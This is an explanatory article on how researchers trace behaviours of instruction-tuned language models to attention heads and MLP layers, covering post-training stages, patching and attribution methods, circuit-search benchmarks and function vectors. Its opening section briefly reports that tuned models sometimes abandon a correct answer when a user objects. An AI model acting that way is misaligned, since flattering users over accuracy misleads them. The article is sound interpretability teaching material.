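# How attention heads and MLP layers produce behaviour in instruction-tuned language models

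## What are attention heads, MLP layers and instruction tuning?

A language model is a program that takes a stretch of text and scores every possible next token (a word or part of a word). It produces text by picking one token, appending it and running again. Nearly all current language models use the transformer, a neural-network design from 2017 that stacks dozens of layers, each with a set of attention heads and one MLP layer. A model with seven billion weights (the numbers that training adjusts) may have about a thousand heads.

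Developers train an instruction-tuned model in two phases. They first train it to predict the next token across a huge body of text, which produces a base model that continues documents. They then train the base model on instructions and good answers so that it behaves as an assistant. The resulting model summarises a page on request, refuses to help build a weapon, and sometimes abandons a correct answer because a user objects. Researchers in mechanistic interpretability study how neural networks compute their outputs, and they try to find the heads and MLP layers that produce these behaviours. They need access to the weights, so most of the evidence comes from models whose weights are published, which usually have 1 to 70 billion of them.

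### One token through one layer

*Forbidden Facts* by Wang, Wang and colleagues (2023) uses the example prompt "The Golden Gate Bridge is in the state of". A language model given this prompt first looks up a vector, a list of numbers, for each token. In Olmo 3 7B, an open model from the Allen Institute for AI, each list has 4,096 entries. The next-token scores will come from the position of the last token, "of", but the starting vector there contains nothing about bridges or California.

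Each layer adds to the running vector at "of" twice. First, every attention head in the layer computes a vector from the positions up to and including "of", and the model adds these vectors to the running vector. Then the MLP layer computes another vector from the running vector at "of" alone, and the model adds that too. After any layer, the running vector is the starting vector plus everything that heads and MLP layers have added so far. *A Mathematical Framework for Transformer Circuits* (Elhage, Nanda and colleagues, 2021) treats this running sum, the residual stream, as a communication channel that does no processing of its own. One layer can affect a later one only by adding to the stream. A later component can cancel an earlier contribution by adding its negative.

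What a head adds at position i has a compact formula, here in the arrangement that Ferrando, Sarti and colleagues (2024), in *A Primer on the Inner Workings of Transformer-based Language Models*, use:

```
head(i) = Σ a(i,j) · x(j) · W_V · W_O        sum over positions j ≤ i

a(i,j)  = softmax over j of  (x(i)·W_Q) · (x(j)·W_K) / √d
```

x(j) is the residual-stream vector at position j, and each W is a matrix, a table of learned weights that turns one vector into another. W_V compresses x(j) into a short "value" vector, and W_O expands that to full width. Their product is the head's value-output matrix. The attention weight a(i,j) is how much position j contributes to the head's output at position i. To compute these weights, the head turns the current position into a "query" and every available position into a "key", each d numbers long. It multiplies the query and each key entry by entry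 and adds up the products, which gives one number per pair. Softmax converts those numbers into positive shares that add up to 1. At "of", the end of the prompt, a head might give "Bridge" a share of 0.6 and so carry information from "Bridge" to "of".

Elhage and colleagues point out that the formula has two separable parts. The query and key matrices determine where the head takes information from, and the value and output matrices determine what it takes and what it adds. Two heads with the same attention weights can therefore push the output in opposite directions, so a plot of attention weights explains at most part of what a head does.

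In many newer models, several heads share one key matrix and one value matrix. *GQA* (Ainslie, Lee-Thorp and colleagues, 2023) introduced this design, called grouped-query attention, to make text generation faster. Loading stored keys and values for every new token is slow, and sharing leaves fewer of them to load. In the paper's largest test model, using eight shared groups reduced the time per sample from 1.51 to 0.28 seconds, while the average score fell from 47.2 to 47.1. The 32-billion-weight Olmo 3 has 40 query heads and 8 key-value heads, so five query heads share each key-value head. Each of the 40 heads still has its own queries and output matrix, and so adds its own vector, but editing a value matrix changes five heads at once.

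An MLP layer moves nothing between positions. It is a sum of many neurons, typically a few times as many as the residual stream has entries, and each neuron adds a fixed output vector in a variable amount:

```
MLP(x) = Σ n(u) · w_out(u)                       sum over neurons u

older form:  n(u) = g( x·w_in(u) )
SwiGLU:      n(u) = Swish( x·w_gate(u) ) × ( x·w_in(u) )
```

In the older form, the neuron compares x with one input vector, and a simple function g, such as "replace negatives with zero", turns the match into an activation. Shazeer (2020), in *GLU Variants Improve Transformer*, tested versions with a second input vector, the gate. One of them, SwiGLU, applies the Swish function to the match between x and the gate. Swish(z) is z divided by 1 + e^(−z), which is close to z for large positive values and close to zero for large negative ones, so the gate roughly switches the neuron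 on or off. The gated versions predicted text better than the older form, which Shazeer did not explain and attributed to "divine benevolence". SwiGLU is now standard in open models, including Llama 3, DeepSeek-V2, Qwen 3 and Kimi K2, but the theory behind its success is still poorly understood, according to *The Devil is in the Condition Numbers* (2026).

The gate matters for interpretation because it lets one neuron work in both directions. When the gate is open, the neuron adds its output vector if the match with its input vector is positive and subtracts it if the match is negative. Gerstner and Schütze (2025), in *Understanding Gated Neurons in Transformers from Their Input-Output Functionality*, give the example of an imagined neuron whose input and output vectors both represent the word "review". Its gate detects that a verb should come next, and the neuron then strengthens whatever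 the stream already holds for or against "review". A label like "the review neuron" therefore omits whether the neuron is promoting or suppressing the word. Across 12 models, they found that neurons in early-middle layers tend to reinforce what they detect, while neurons in later layers tend to remove it.

### Why the output score splits into 1,057 terms

After the last layer, the model compares the final vector at "of" with one learned vector per token in its vocabulary. The score for "California" is the product of the final vector and California's vector, c. Since the final vector is a sum, the product is a sum too:

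```
score(California) = embedding·c + Σ head·c + Σ MLP·c
```

The embedding is the starting vector from the lookup. Llama-2-7B-chat, the 2023 assistant that Wang and colleagues studied, has 32 layers with 32 heads each. That gives 1,024 head terms, 32 MLP terms and one embedding term, or 1,057 in all. Each term is its component's direct logit attribution, where a logit is a score before the model converts scores into probabilities. Researchers often split a logit difference instead, such as California's score minus Florida's. A component that raises both scores equally then contributes zero, because it favours neither.

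Rescaling complicates this split in two places. Before the final comparison, the model rescales the vector, which Llama 2 does by dividing it by its root-mean-square size. That divisor depends on all 1,057 contributions together, so the sum is exact only if we take the divisor from the full run and hold it fixed. Models also rescale inside the layers. Most rescale the input to each block of heads and each MLP layer (the x in the formulas above is really a rescaled x), which leaves the sum intact. Olmo 3 rescales the outputs instead, according to the configuration in *Olmo 3* (Ettinger, Bertsch and colleagues, 2025), so the heads in a layer share a further divisor before their vectors enter the stream.

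The other, more serious qualification is that a term counts only what a component adds directly at the last position, so a component can have a term near zero and still be indispensable. A head in layer 5, for example, also changes the input of everything in layers 6 to 32. Whatever heads and MLP layers add at "Bridge" affects the output only when a later head moves that information to the last position.

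### How a base model becomes an assistant

Post-training, the phase that follows pretraining, usually starts with supervised fine-tuning (SFT). The model trains on example conversations with the same next-token objective as in pretraining, but developers commonly count errors only on the answer, not on the user's text. For *Llama 2*, Touvron, Martin and colleagues (2023) stopped collecting examples at 27,540, after finding that a small, clean set gave better results than millions of lower-quality examples. Some later models have used much larger sets, such as Olmo 3 Instruct, which used about 2.15 million prompts.

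The next stage is preference optimisation. In direct preference optimisation (DPO), each training item is a prompt with a better and a worse answer. Training raises the probability of the better answer relative to the worse one, measured against the model as it was before this stage. The pairs can be made without human judges. For many of Olmo 3's roughly 260,000 prompts, Ettinger and colleagues took the better answer from a large model and the worse one from a very small model.

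In reinforcement learning (RL), the model writes answers, and training makes the ones that score highly more likely. For Llama 2, the scores came from reward models, networks that Touvron and colleagues trained on more than a million human choices between two answers. For Olmo 3, the scores came largely from programs that check answers, for example by testing whether a mathematical result is right.

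The stages do not all move the same behaviours. These are the scores of Olmo 3 7B Instruct after each one:

| Test | After SFT | After DPO | After RL |
|---|---|---|---|
| IFEval (obeying checkable instructions) | 81.7 | 82.0 | 85.6 |
| MATH (competition problems) | 65.1 | 79.6 | 87.3 |
| AlpacaEval 2 (judged quality of chat answers) | 21.8 | 43.3 | 40.9 |
| Safety | 89.5 | 89.9 | 87.6 |

Instruction following and safe responses are largely in place after SFT, while rated chat quality doubles with DPO. A good first step in finding the components behind a refusal is therefore to compare checkpoints from before and after SFT.

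Tuned models also take their input in a particular format, a chat template that wraps each message in role markers. Llama 2's template, for example, has one pair of markers around the user's turn and another around the system prompt, which holds the developer's standing instructions. These markers are tokens, so they have their own residual-stream vectors at every layer. Some of them sit between the end of the user's text and the start of the answer, where information about the request can collect before the first word of the reply. Laubrock (2026), in *Represented but misread*, reviews several comparisons of base and chat models which suggest that much of what chat tuning adds is concentrated at these positions. An experiment that leaves out the template may therefore miss the mechanisms it was designed to find.

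The base and tuned versions of a model have the same layers, heads and neurons. Only the values of the weights differ, so head 9 of layer 18 in one version has an exact counterpart in the other. Any difference in behaviour on the same input must come from the changed weights, and researchers can swap parts between the two versions to see which changes affect the behaviour. For several model families, developers also publish versions from the training stages in between. *Answering in the User's Variety* (2026) lists these series of versions for OLMo 2, OLMo 3, Tülu 3 and Zephyr, and *Coopshift* (2026) compares seven families at three stages each.

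Comparing a base model with its tuned version requires checking which checkpoint the tuned version was trained from, though. *Coopshift* notes that the fine-tuned InternLM2 chat model comes from InternLM2-Base, not from "InternLM2-7B", which had extra pretraining. For Olmo 3, Ettinger and colleagues started the Instruct SFT stage from a model they had already fine-tuned on long reasoning traces, because this raised average scores by 3.3 points, although both papers place the Instruct SFT checkpoint directly after the base model. Part of the difference between the Olmo 3 base and Instruct SFT models therefore comes from reasoning training.

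### Four meanings of "this head implements the behaviour"

Papers on model components often say that a head "implements" refusal or "is responsible for" following an instruction. Such a statement can mean at least four different things, each of which requires its own test.

The weakest claim is that a researcher can read the relevant information at that place. The usual test is a probe, a simple classifier trained on the model's internal vectors. A successful probe implies little about behaviour. In every model Laubrock tested, probes recovered almost perfectly whether statements with and without negation were true, but the answers of several base models did not reflect this information. Post-training corrected the answers.

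A head is necessary for a behaviour if the behaviour disappears without it. Researchers test this by ablation, which means removing the head's output or replacing it with something uninformative. A head is sufficient if restoring it alone brings the behaviour back. The common test for this is activation patching, which means copying the head's output from one run of the model into another. A head can be sufficient without being necessary, for example when a second head adds the same vector and either one is enough. It can also be necessary without being sufficient if the behaviour needs both heads.

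Wang and colleagues told Llama-2-7B-chat to complete facts but never to say a certain word. When the forbidden word was the right answer, the odds of that answer fell more than a thousandfold. They then took components' contributions from those runs and put them into the final sum of runs that forbade an irrelevant word. Swapping in 35 of the 1,057 components (28 heads and 7 MLP layers) suppressed the right answer as strongly, on average, as swapping in all of them. The 35 are therefore sufficient together, with the rest of the sum left in place, but the result does not show that any one of them is necessary. Because the swap changed only the final sum, it also does not show what earlier processing led those heads to add what they did.

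The strongest claim is that the head's own weights store the behaviour. Sun, Zhang and colleagues (2026) argue in *Weight Patching* that patching outputs cannot establish this, since a head may only gather or amplify a signal from earlier components. Copying its output would then restore the behaviour even if tuning had never altered the head. They instead copy a component's weights from the tuned model into the base model. For heads, they copy only the query and output matrices, since other heads may share the keys and values. The method can find only what differs between the two models. If the base model already had a mechanism and tuning did not change its weights, copying them has no effect, however much the behaviour depends on it.

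## How do researchers find the components behind a behaviour?

Weight patching needs two related models, but most searches for components stay inside a single model. Many of their methods come from work on one type of sentence in GPT-2 small, a base model from 2019 with 12 layers of 12 heads each. An example is "When Mary and John went to the store, John gave a drink to", which should continue with "Mary". GPT-2 small scores the right name above the wrong one in 99.3% of such sentences, with an average logit difference of 3.56. *Interpretability in the Wild* (Wang, Variengien and colleagues, 2022) attributed most of this behaviour to 26 of the model's 144 heads. The task is very different from what a chat assistant does, but researchers still use it to check new methods because they know roughly which components a method should find.

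### Observing without intervening

The simplest evidence is a head's attention pattern. At the last position of the sentence, three heads place on average 0.59 of their attention on "Mary", which suggests that they copy the name to the output. Wang and colleagues compared the heads' attention with their outputs and found that the more a head attended to a name, the more its output raised that name's score, with a correlation above 0.81. They called these heads name movers. Two other heads attend in the same way but lower the score of the name they attend to, so the attention pattern alone would not distinguish them from the name movers.

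Researchers can search with linear probes by training one probe on each head's output, using labelled examples such as requests marked harmful or harmless, and then ranking the heads by probe accuracy. *Locate, Steer, and Improve* (Zhang, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) treats such a ranking as a way to pick candidates for causal tests. A head can score highly even if no later component uses the information in its output.

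Direct logit attribution is closer to behaviour and takes only one run of the model. A related technique, the logit lens, multiplies an intermediate vector by every token's output vector and lists the tokens with the highest scores. Researchers first applied it to the residual stream and then to the separate outputs of attention and MLP layers, as Rai, Zhou and colleagues (2024) describe in *A Practical Review of Mechanistic Interpretability for Transformer-Based Language Models*. Both techniques miss indirect effects. In the Mary-and-John sentence, four heads contribute little to the score directly but matter because they change where the name movers attend. Direct logit attribution misses one head that matters for refusal for the same reason.

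### Inferring a head's function from its weights

All of these observations depend on which prompts the researcher happened to run. Elhelo and Geva (2024), in *Inferring Functionality of Attention Heads from their Parameters*, avoid prompts altogether. Their method, MAPS, multiplies a head's value and output matrices by the model's token vectors on both sides:

```
M = E · W_V · W_O · U
```

E holds the starting vector of every token, and U holds the vectors that turn the final residual stream into scores. The entry of M in row "France" and column "Paris" estimates how much the head would raise the score of "Paris" if it attended only to "France". With a vocabulary of 50,000 tokens, M has 2.5 billion entries, so nobody can read it whole. MAPS instead tests a list of pairs that share a relation, such as (France, Paris) and (Egypt, Cairo). It counts how often the second token is among the top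 k entries in the first token's row:

```
score = share of pairs (s, t) with t among the top k of row s
```

For most relations, k is 10, but it is 25 in Llama 3.1, which has a larger vocabulary. Elhelo and Geva count a head as implementing the relation if its score reaches 15%. They flip the sign of the row to find heads that suppress the second token.

Researchers tested 20 relations in six models: GPT-2 xl, Phi-2, Pythia 6.9B and 12B, and Llama 3.1 8B and 70B. The relations covered facts, grammar, translation and simple string operations. One test compared the heads' scores for these relations with what the heads output on prompts such as "This is a document about England". In Llama 3.1 8B, the correlation was 0.85 for countries and capitals but only 0.36 for a word and its last letter, so some heads do something different once a word has context.

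The other test removed the heads that MAPS had picked, up to 150 in most models. These are some of the accuracies for Pythia 12B:

| Relation | All heads | Without MAPS heads | Without as many random heads | Other tasks, before and after removing MAPS heads |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Country to capital | 0.97 | 0.00 | 0.95 | 0.89 → 0.90 |
| Name copying | 1.00 | 0.24 | 1.00 | 0.90 → 0.92 |
| Copying | 1.00 | 0.68 | 1.00 | 0.95 → 0.88 |
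| Adjective to comparative | 0.91 | 0.20 | 0.82 | 0.92 → 0.63 |

The heads for capitals are important and specific to that task. The heads for comparatives are also important, but removing them damages unrelated tasks too. In Llama 3.1, the drops in performance were often smaller, but they still exceeded both comparisons for 9 of 11 relations.

Researchers can also use MAPS in the other direction, starting with a head and looking for its function. Elhelo and Geva listed the tokens that each head transforms most strongly and what it maps them to, then had GPT-4o look for a pattern. In GPT-2 xl and Pythia 6.9B, GPT-4o found one for 60–96% of heads in the middle and upper layers. When people checked its answers, GPT-4o was right 80% of the time about whether there was a pattern.

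MAPS has two serious limitations for studying the behaviours of chat models. It uses only the value and output matrices, so it cannot show when a head will attend to "France". It also covers only functions that pairs of single tokens can express, which excludes behaviours such as refusing a harmful request or answering in exactly three sentences.

### Ablation and what to put in a head's place

Researchers can ablate a head by replacing its output with zero, an average or the head's output on another prompt, and each replacement removes something different.

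Setting a head's output to zero is the crudest choice. Later layers may rely on the head's usual output as a constant, so removing it can cause damage unrelated to the behaviour. Wang and colleagues found the results of zeroing noisy and used averages instead. An average keeps whatever its prompts share and removes whatever varies across them. Averaging over sentences like the Mary-and-John one would have preserved the information that one name occurs twice, which is half of the solution, so they averaged over sentences with three unrelated names.

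The last option, resampling, uses the head's output from one other prompt. Its main advantage, as Mueller, Geiger and colleagues (2025) point out in *MIB*, is that the head only takes values it actually produces on some input.

None of the three accounts for redundancy. When Wang and colleagues ablated the name movers, other heads that normally do not copy the name began copying it. A small drop after ablation may therefore mean either that the head is unimportant or that something else took over its work. Ablating one component at a time also hides joint effects. GPT-2 small still did well when they removed any one MLP layer other than the first, but it failed when they removed all the MLP layers after the first together.

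### Activation patching with numbers

Activation patching uses a clean prompt, which produces the behaviour, and a corrupted prompt, which differs in a way that changes it. For example, the clean prompt could be the sentence above, and the corrupted prompt could be the same sentence ending in "Mary gave a drink to", where the right answer is "John". The researcher runs the model on both prompts and measures the score of "Mary" minus the score of "John" each time.

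Suppose the difference is 4 in the clean run and −2 in the corrupted run. The researcher runs the corrupted prompt again, but replaces one head's output with its stored output from the clean run and lets all later layers recompute. The difference rises to 1:

```
recovered = (patched − corrupted) / (clean − corrupted)
          = (1 − (−2)) / (4 − (−2))
          = 3 / 6 = 0.5
```

The head recovers half of the gap. This tests how far it is sufficient when everything else remains corrupted.

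Patching in the opposite direction tests how necessary the head is. The researcher runs the model on the clean prompt but replaces the head's output with its output from the corrupted prompt. If the difference falls from 4 to 3, the model has lost only a sixth of the gap between the clean and corrupted results. This small loss is compatible with a larger recovery in the first test if other heads carry the same information. If several heads in a chain must all work, restoring one recovers little, while corrupting one causes a large loss. The fractions for different heads need not add up to 1, so a recovery of 0.5 does not mean that a head is half of the mechanism.

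The choice of corrupted prompt determines what the experiment tests. Mueller and colleagues point out that replacing a name in the sentence with a random one changes the task to choosing the right name over a random name. The experiment may then miss a head that recognises names in general, because that head does the same thing in both runs. The choice of score matters too. Wang and colleagues tracked both the logit difference and the probability of the right name. GPT-2 small almost always ranked the right name above the wrong one, but gave it an average probability of only 49%. The rest went to other words, such as "the" or "him".

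In *In-Context Learning Amplifies a Latent Symbolic Circuit*, Wessel (2026) gave Gemma 2 2B patterns of arbitrary tokens in which the third token repeats the first. The model completed 17% of them correctly after one example and 99% after ten. Wessel then used patching to copy the outputs of three groups of heads from ten-example runs into one-example runs, which raised accuracy to 88%.

The patch might simply have copied the finished answer. Copying only the last group, the heads that retrieve the answer, gave 67%, so some of the recovery came from earlier processing, though a copied answer could still explain a good part of it. In a more convincing version with no examples, Wessel patched 16 of the model's 208 heads while it read the same two tokens, A and B. The model continued with A in 56% of cases (1% without a patch) when the patch came from a run where the third token repeats the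 first, and with B in 73% of cases (8% without a patch) when it came from a run where the third repeats the second.

### Path patching

Activation patching changes everything downstream of a head, so researchers cannot tell which later component used the change. Path patching replaces the head's output only in the input to one chosen component, while all other components still receive the original.

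Wang and colleagues introduced the technique and worked backwards from the output. They first patched the direct path from each head to the final scores, using activations from sentences with three random names. Only a few heads in the last layers, including the three name movers, had a large effect. They then patched the paths from earlier heads to the name movers' queries, which determine where the name movers attend. This revealed the four heads that direct logit attribution misses. These heads keep the name movers from attending to the repeated name.

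The result is a circuit because it includes the connections between heads. The paths that the researchers called "direct" could still run through MLP layers, so these connections include whatever those layers contributed. The researchers left a closer study of the MLP layers to later work.

Researchers checking paths by hand can follow only the most promising ones, because there are so many. GPT-2 small has 9,504 pairs of heads in which one is in an earlier layer than the other, before counting MLP layers or separating queries, keys and values.

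### Attribution patching

Even patching whole components adds up. Activation patching needs a separate forward pass (one run of the model) for each component, which for the heads and MLP layers of Llama-2-7B-chat means 1,056 per prompt pair. Attribution patching estimates all the effects together:

```
effect of patching ≈ (a_clean − a_corrupted) · ∂m/∂a
```

Here a is a component's output and m is the measured score, such as the logit difference. The gradient ∂m/∂a gives the change in m for a tiny change in each entry of a. Multiplying it by the difference in a between the two runs estimates how much m would change if the whole output were replaced. Two forward passes give the clean and corrupted outputs, and one backward pass gives the gradients for every component. For 100 prompt pairs, this takes 300 passes instead of 105,600.

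The estimate fails when the slope changes between the two runs. Suppose m rises one-for-one with a head's signal until the signal reaches 1, then stays flat. If the signal is 0 in the corrupted run and 3 in the clean run, real patching would change m by 1. But the gradient at the clean run is 0, so the estimated effect is 3 × 0 = 0, and attribution patching would discard a head that accounts for the whole effect.

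Integrated gradients reduce this error by averaging the gradient at several points between the two runs. With five points, at 0.6, 1.2, 1.8, 2.4 and 3, only the first lies on the slope, so the average gradient is 0.2 and the estimate is 0.6, which is too low but no longer zero. *What Drives Representation Steering?* (2026), which applies the technique to refusal, places each point in the middle of its step instead. This gives 1.2 in the example. For smooth curves, it also makes the error shrink faster as the number of steps grows, without extra computation.

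*RelP* (2025) replaces the gradient with a relevance score. It passes the output score backwards through the network and, at each layer, divides it among the components that contributed, keeping the total the same. RelP again needs only one backward pass, as *How Much Do Circuits Tell Us?* (2026) notes when comparing it with integrated gradients.

### Automated circuit search

A program can search for a circuit by itself if scoring each connection takes little compute, or if enough computing time is available. *Understanding AI from the Inside* (Barez, Wu and colleagues, 2026) reviews three families of methods.

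ACDC, short for automatic circuit discovery, automates path patching. It treats the model as a graph whose edges are the connections between components. Starting at the output, it tests one edge at a time by replacing the value passed along it with the value from the corrupted run. If the measured score changes by less than a chosen threshold, ACDC deletes the edge. Otherwise it keeps the edge and moves on to the ones that feed it. Each test needs its own forward pass. The result depends on the threshold, and also on the order of the tests because each deletion changes the model used in the next test.

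Edge attribution patching (EAP) applies the gradient formula to edges. It scores all the edges at once, and the researcher keeps those with the largest effects. EAP-IG adds integrated gradients. One variant takes steps between the two prompts' input embeddings and needs only a few passes. Another takes steps separately at each layer, so the number of passes also grows with the number of layers.

The remaining family of methods learns a mask, which gives each edge or component an adjustable weight. Training switches off as many of them as possible while preserving the behaviour. Causal Head Gating does this for attention heads. Because the mask treats all parts together, it can account for redundancy, which scoring parts one at a time cannot. Barez and colleagues report that masks usually give smaller circuits, but that the results depend on chance and on training settings.

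### How the search methods rank

Mueller and colleagues built the Mechanistic Interpretability Benchmark (MIB) to compare such methods on equal terms. Its circuit track covers the Mary-and-John task, arithmetic, simple multiple-choice questions about colours, and school science questions from the ARC dataset. The models are GPT-2 small, Qwen 2.5 0.5B, Gemma 2 2B and Llama 3.1 8B. For each circuit, the benchmark replaces everything outside it with outputs from a counterfactual prompt and computes its faithfulness:

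```
f = (m(circuit) − m(nothing kept)) / (m(full model) − m(nothing kept))
```

This is the recovered fraction from the worked example, applied to a whole circuit. A value of 1 means that the circuit prefers the right answer exactly as strongly as the full model does. The benchmark computes f for circuits that keep between 0.1% and 100% of the edges and summarises the curve in two ways. The circuit–model distance (CMD) is the average gap between f and 1, so 0 is best. The circuit performance ratio (CPR) is the average of f itself, so higher is better. These are some of the CMD scores:

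| Method | Mary-and-John, GPT-2 | Mary-and-John, Qwen | Mary-and-John, Llama | Multiple choice, Llama | Hard ARC, Llama |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Random edges | 0.75 | 0.72 | 0.74 | 0.74 | 0.74 |
| Exact edge patching | 0.02 | 0.49 | – | – | – |
| EAP | 0.03 | 0.15 | 0.01 | 0.09 | 0.18 |
| EAP-IG, steps at the input | 0.03 | 0.02 | 0.01 | 0.14 | 0.22 |
| EAP-IG, steps at each layer | 0.03 | 0.01 | 0.01 | 0.13 | 0.37 |
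| Learned mask | 0.03 | 0.03 | – | – | – |
| Attribution patching of whole components | 0.38 | 0.33 | 0.29 | 0.32 | 0.69 |

EAP-IG with steps at the input had the best average on both measures. Its lead over plain EAP is slim on CMD, where their averages across the eleven combinations of model and task are 0.07 and 0.08. The lead is wider on CPR, at 1.56 against 0.93 on the benchmark's private test set.

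Exact patching of every edge performed much worse on Qwen than methods that approximate it, though it should do at least as well. Mueller and colleagues suggest this may be because exact patching is so slow that they ran it on too few examples. They also suggest a more fundamental reason, that the effect of removing one edge may not predict the effect of removing many.

Circuits built from whole heads and MLP layers score low partly because of how the benchmark counts size. Keeping a head means keeping all its outgoing edges, so a circuit made of heads looks large even when it contains the right heads. The low scores are therefore weak evidence that the methods rank heads wrongly. On CPR, whole-component methods even did best on multiple choice in Llama.

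No method has been consistently best in later comparisons. *Findings of the BlackboxNLP 2025 Shared Task* (Arad, Belinkov and colleagues, 2025) covers eight new methods that three teams entered in the circuit track. One team averaged the scores of several existing methods and raised CPR on the Mary-and-John task in GPT-2 from 1.85 to 2.43. Another team discarded edges whose effect changed sign when it redrew the training prompts. This matched or improved CMD in most cases but did worse on multiple choice in Llama, with 0.45 compared with 0.09 for plain EAP. Arad and colleagues conclude that the best method depends on the measure.

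CPR is also higher for circuits that favour the right answer more strongly than the full model does, for instance because they leave out heads that make that answer less likely. *Slaying the Hydra* (2026) introduces a method that accounts for interactions between components and compares it with a rival method on twelve combinations from the benchmark. The rival had the higher CPR, mostly because its circuits exceeded the full model's preference for the right answer. The new method's circuits were closer to the full model, with a total of 9.1 against the rival's 1.0 when 1 minus CMD is summed over the twelve combinations.

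The evidence on ACDC conflicts. In *CircuitKIT*, Seth, Gosalia and colleagues (2026) ran six algorithms on the Mary-and-John task in GPT-2 small. ACDC took 3,322 seconds, against 66 for EAP and 87 for EAP-IG, and its circuit recovered 0.21 of the behaviour under patching, while both of the others recovered all of it. In *Many Circuits, One Mechanism* (2026), ACDC's circuits kept 79–99% of the accuracy of four models with up to 1.4 billion weights, while EAP-IG circuits of the same size kept 2–15%. Differences in design could explain the conflict. Seth and colleagues compared sets of whole components at a fixed size, and they do not present their result as a general ranking. *Many Circuits, One Mechanism* counted edges and used the size at which ACDC had stopped. EAP-IG needed 1.5 to 5 times as many edges to become faithful. Together, the results may mean that EAP-IG finds a good circuit quickly,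 while ACDC can find a smaller one but takes longer. Faithfulness scores for both methods also depend on the kind of ablation used.

### What to measure in a chat model

Every task in the benchmark has a short correct answer and an obvious wrong one, so researchers can subtract the wrong answer's score from the correct answer's. But a chat model's refusal can be a paragraph long and worded in hundreds of ways, so they must first decide how to measure refusal as a number.

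The option that needs the least compute is to measure a single token. Right after the template's marker for the assistant's turn, researchers can subtract the score of "Sure" from the score of "I", on the assumption that "I" begins "I can't help with that". This difference takes one forward pass to compute and has a gradient, so every method above applies. But "I" also begins "I'd be happy to", and a model that no longer scores "I" higher may refuse with "Sorry" instead.

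A broader score can cover more of the answer. One example is the log-probability of a whole fixed reply, which also has a gradient. *Wired for Overconfidence* (2026) runs EAP-IG on a measure of how much confidence the model expresses, for which there is no single right token. Researchers can also use an internal score, such as how far the residual stream points in a direction that separates refused requests from answered ones. The search then finds the components that write to this direction. Whether they cause refusals depends on whether the direction does, which researchers must test separately.

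The most realistic measure is to let the model write its reply and have a person or another model judge it. Ablation and patching work with this measure, but attribution patching does not, because gradients can't pass through the choice of a token at each step. Generating full replies also multiplies the compute needed. Testing 1,056 components on one prompt with 200-token replies takes about 211,000 forward steps, so it makes sense to rank components with a score that is quick to compute and generate full replies only for the shortlist.

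Prompt pairs are also harder to construct. Gradient methods compare the two runs position by position, so both prompts must have the same number of tokens and follow the same template. "How do I build a bomb?" and "How do I build a shed?" would probably work, but polite and rude versions of a long request usually would not. Seth and colleagues consider the lack of well-formed pairs the main reason why researchers have rarely searched for circuits outside the standard tasks.

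Some newer methods need no corrupted prompt. In *Beyond Patching*, Zhang, Zhao and colleagues (2026) collect gradients over several paraphrases of the same prompt and keep the directions that recur. On twelve tasks in GPT-2 small and Pythia 160M, their method matched or beat the EAP family. They did not test chat models.

Researchers also choose whether to average over prompts. Most search methods pool many prompts of one type to reduce noise, which works well when all of them follow a template. Users' requests vary much more, and the components involved may vary with them. Barez and colleagues point to recent work that extends EAP-IG to a single natural-language prompt, though the resulting circuit explains the model's behaviour only on that prompt.

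### Controls

Removing fifty heads from a model can impair almost any behaviour, so researchers need a comparison to interpret a drop in performance. The basic control is to remove the same number of random heads, several times over. Elhelo and Geva did this five times per relation in Pythia 12B. Removing random heads reduced accuracy by at most 13%, while removing the heads identified with MAPS reduced it by at least 32%. They also tested other relations to see whether the heads matter for this behaviour in particular or for the model's performance in general. A study of refusal heads could likewise test whether the model still answers ordinary questions without them. Barez and colleagues complain that many papers lack such baselines.

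Researchers need controls to tell what a patch carries. When Wessel patched random heads in the version without examples, accuracy stayed below 1%. Wessel also took patches from runs that followed the same rule with entirely different tokens. In Llama 3.1 8B, for the heads thought to carry the rule, these patches worked as well as patches from runs with matching tokens, so the heads' outputs probably represent the rule itself. In Gemma, these patches kept about two-thirds of the effect. Wessel then averaged and summed the outputs of 29 heads and added the resulting vector to the residual stream. This raised accuracy without examples from 1% to 86%. Adding random vectors of the same length gave 0.5%, so the gain did not come from merely disturbing the model.

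Researchers also need held-out prompts, because ranking a thousand components on fifty prompts will make some look important by chance. They should choose the components on one set of prompts and report the effect on another, preferably one that differs in more than wording. Mueller and colleagues keep a private test set whose Mary-and-John sentences use names and objects that don't appear in the public data.

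Finally, researchers studying a chat model should check the text it writes after the intervention. Suppose that ablating ten heads reverses the model's preference for "I" over "Sure". The logit difference is the same whether the model now complies, opens with "Sure" but refuses in the next sentence, or produces gibberish.

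## Which components carry out an instruction?

Researchers found attention heads that carry a task inferred from examples before they looked for the components behind instructions. Given the prompt "Japan: Tokyo, Chile: Santiago, Egypt:", a language model continues with "Cairo" without being told to name capitals. In 2024, Todd and colleagues traced this behaviour to a small set of heads. They summed the heads' outputs into one vector per task, called a function vector, and found that adding it to the residual stream makes the model perform the task without any examples. *Do different prompting methods yield a common task representation in language models?* (Davidson, Gureckis and colleagues, 2025) extends the method to written instructions and compares the heads identified from instructions with those identified from examples.

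### Function vectors from examples and from instructions

Todd and colleagues' method is a form of activation patching. The researcher gives the model prompts with ten correct examples and averages each head's output at the last token. Next, the researcher shuffles the answers among the examples, so that the prompt no longer defines a task, and replaces one head's output at a time with its average from the correct prompts:

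```
effect(head) = P(right answer | head set to its task average) − P(right answer)
```

The researcher measures both probabilities on the shuffled prompts and keeps the heads with the largest effects across many tasks. The sum of these heads' average outputs for a given task is that task's function vector, which the researcher adds about a third of the way through the model.

Davidson and colleagues replaced the examples with instructions such as "Map country names to their capitals". They replaced the shuffled examples with random tokens, Wikipedia passages and instructions for other tasks, all matched to the real instruction in length and in the probability the model assigned them. They tested 50 simple tasks, including antonyms, translation and picking a word from a list. Llama 3.1 8B Instruct answered 8% of the bare queries correctly, and 85% when a good instruction came first. In the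 best models, adding an instruction's function vector to the bare query raised accuracy from below 20% to above 50%. The outputs of 20 heads therefore produce much of an instruction's effect, but not all of it.

The two searches mostly picked different heads. The top 20 heads for each kind of prompt had only 7 in common in Llama 3.2 3B and 4 in Llama 3.1 8B, and these counts were the same in the base and tuned versions. Two random sets of 20 heads in models of this size would share fewer than one on average, so the overlap is still well above chance.

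Post-training mainly changed the depth of the heads that matter only for instructions. In the base models, these heads lie several layers deeper, on average, than those that matter only for examples, but in the tuned models the two groups lie at almost the same depth. The outputs of the heads that matter for both did not become more alike between the two kinds of prompt. In OLMo 2 7B, instruction vectors became more effective after SFT and again after DPO, but the final RL stage changed little.

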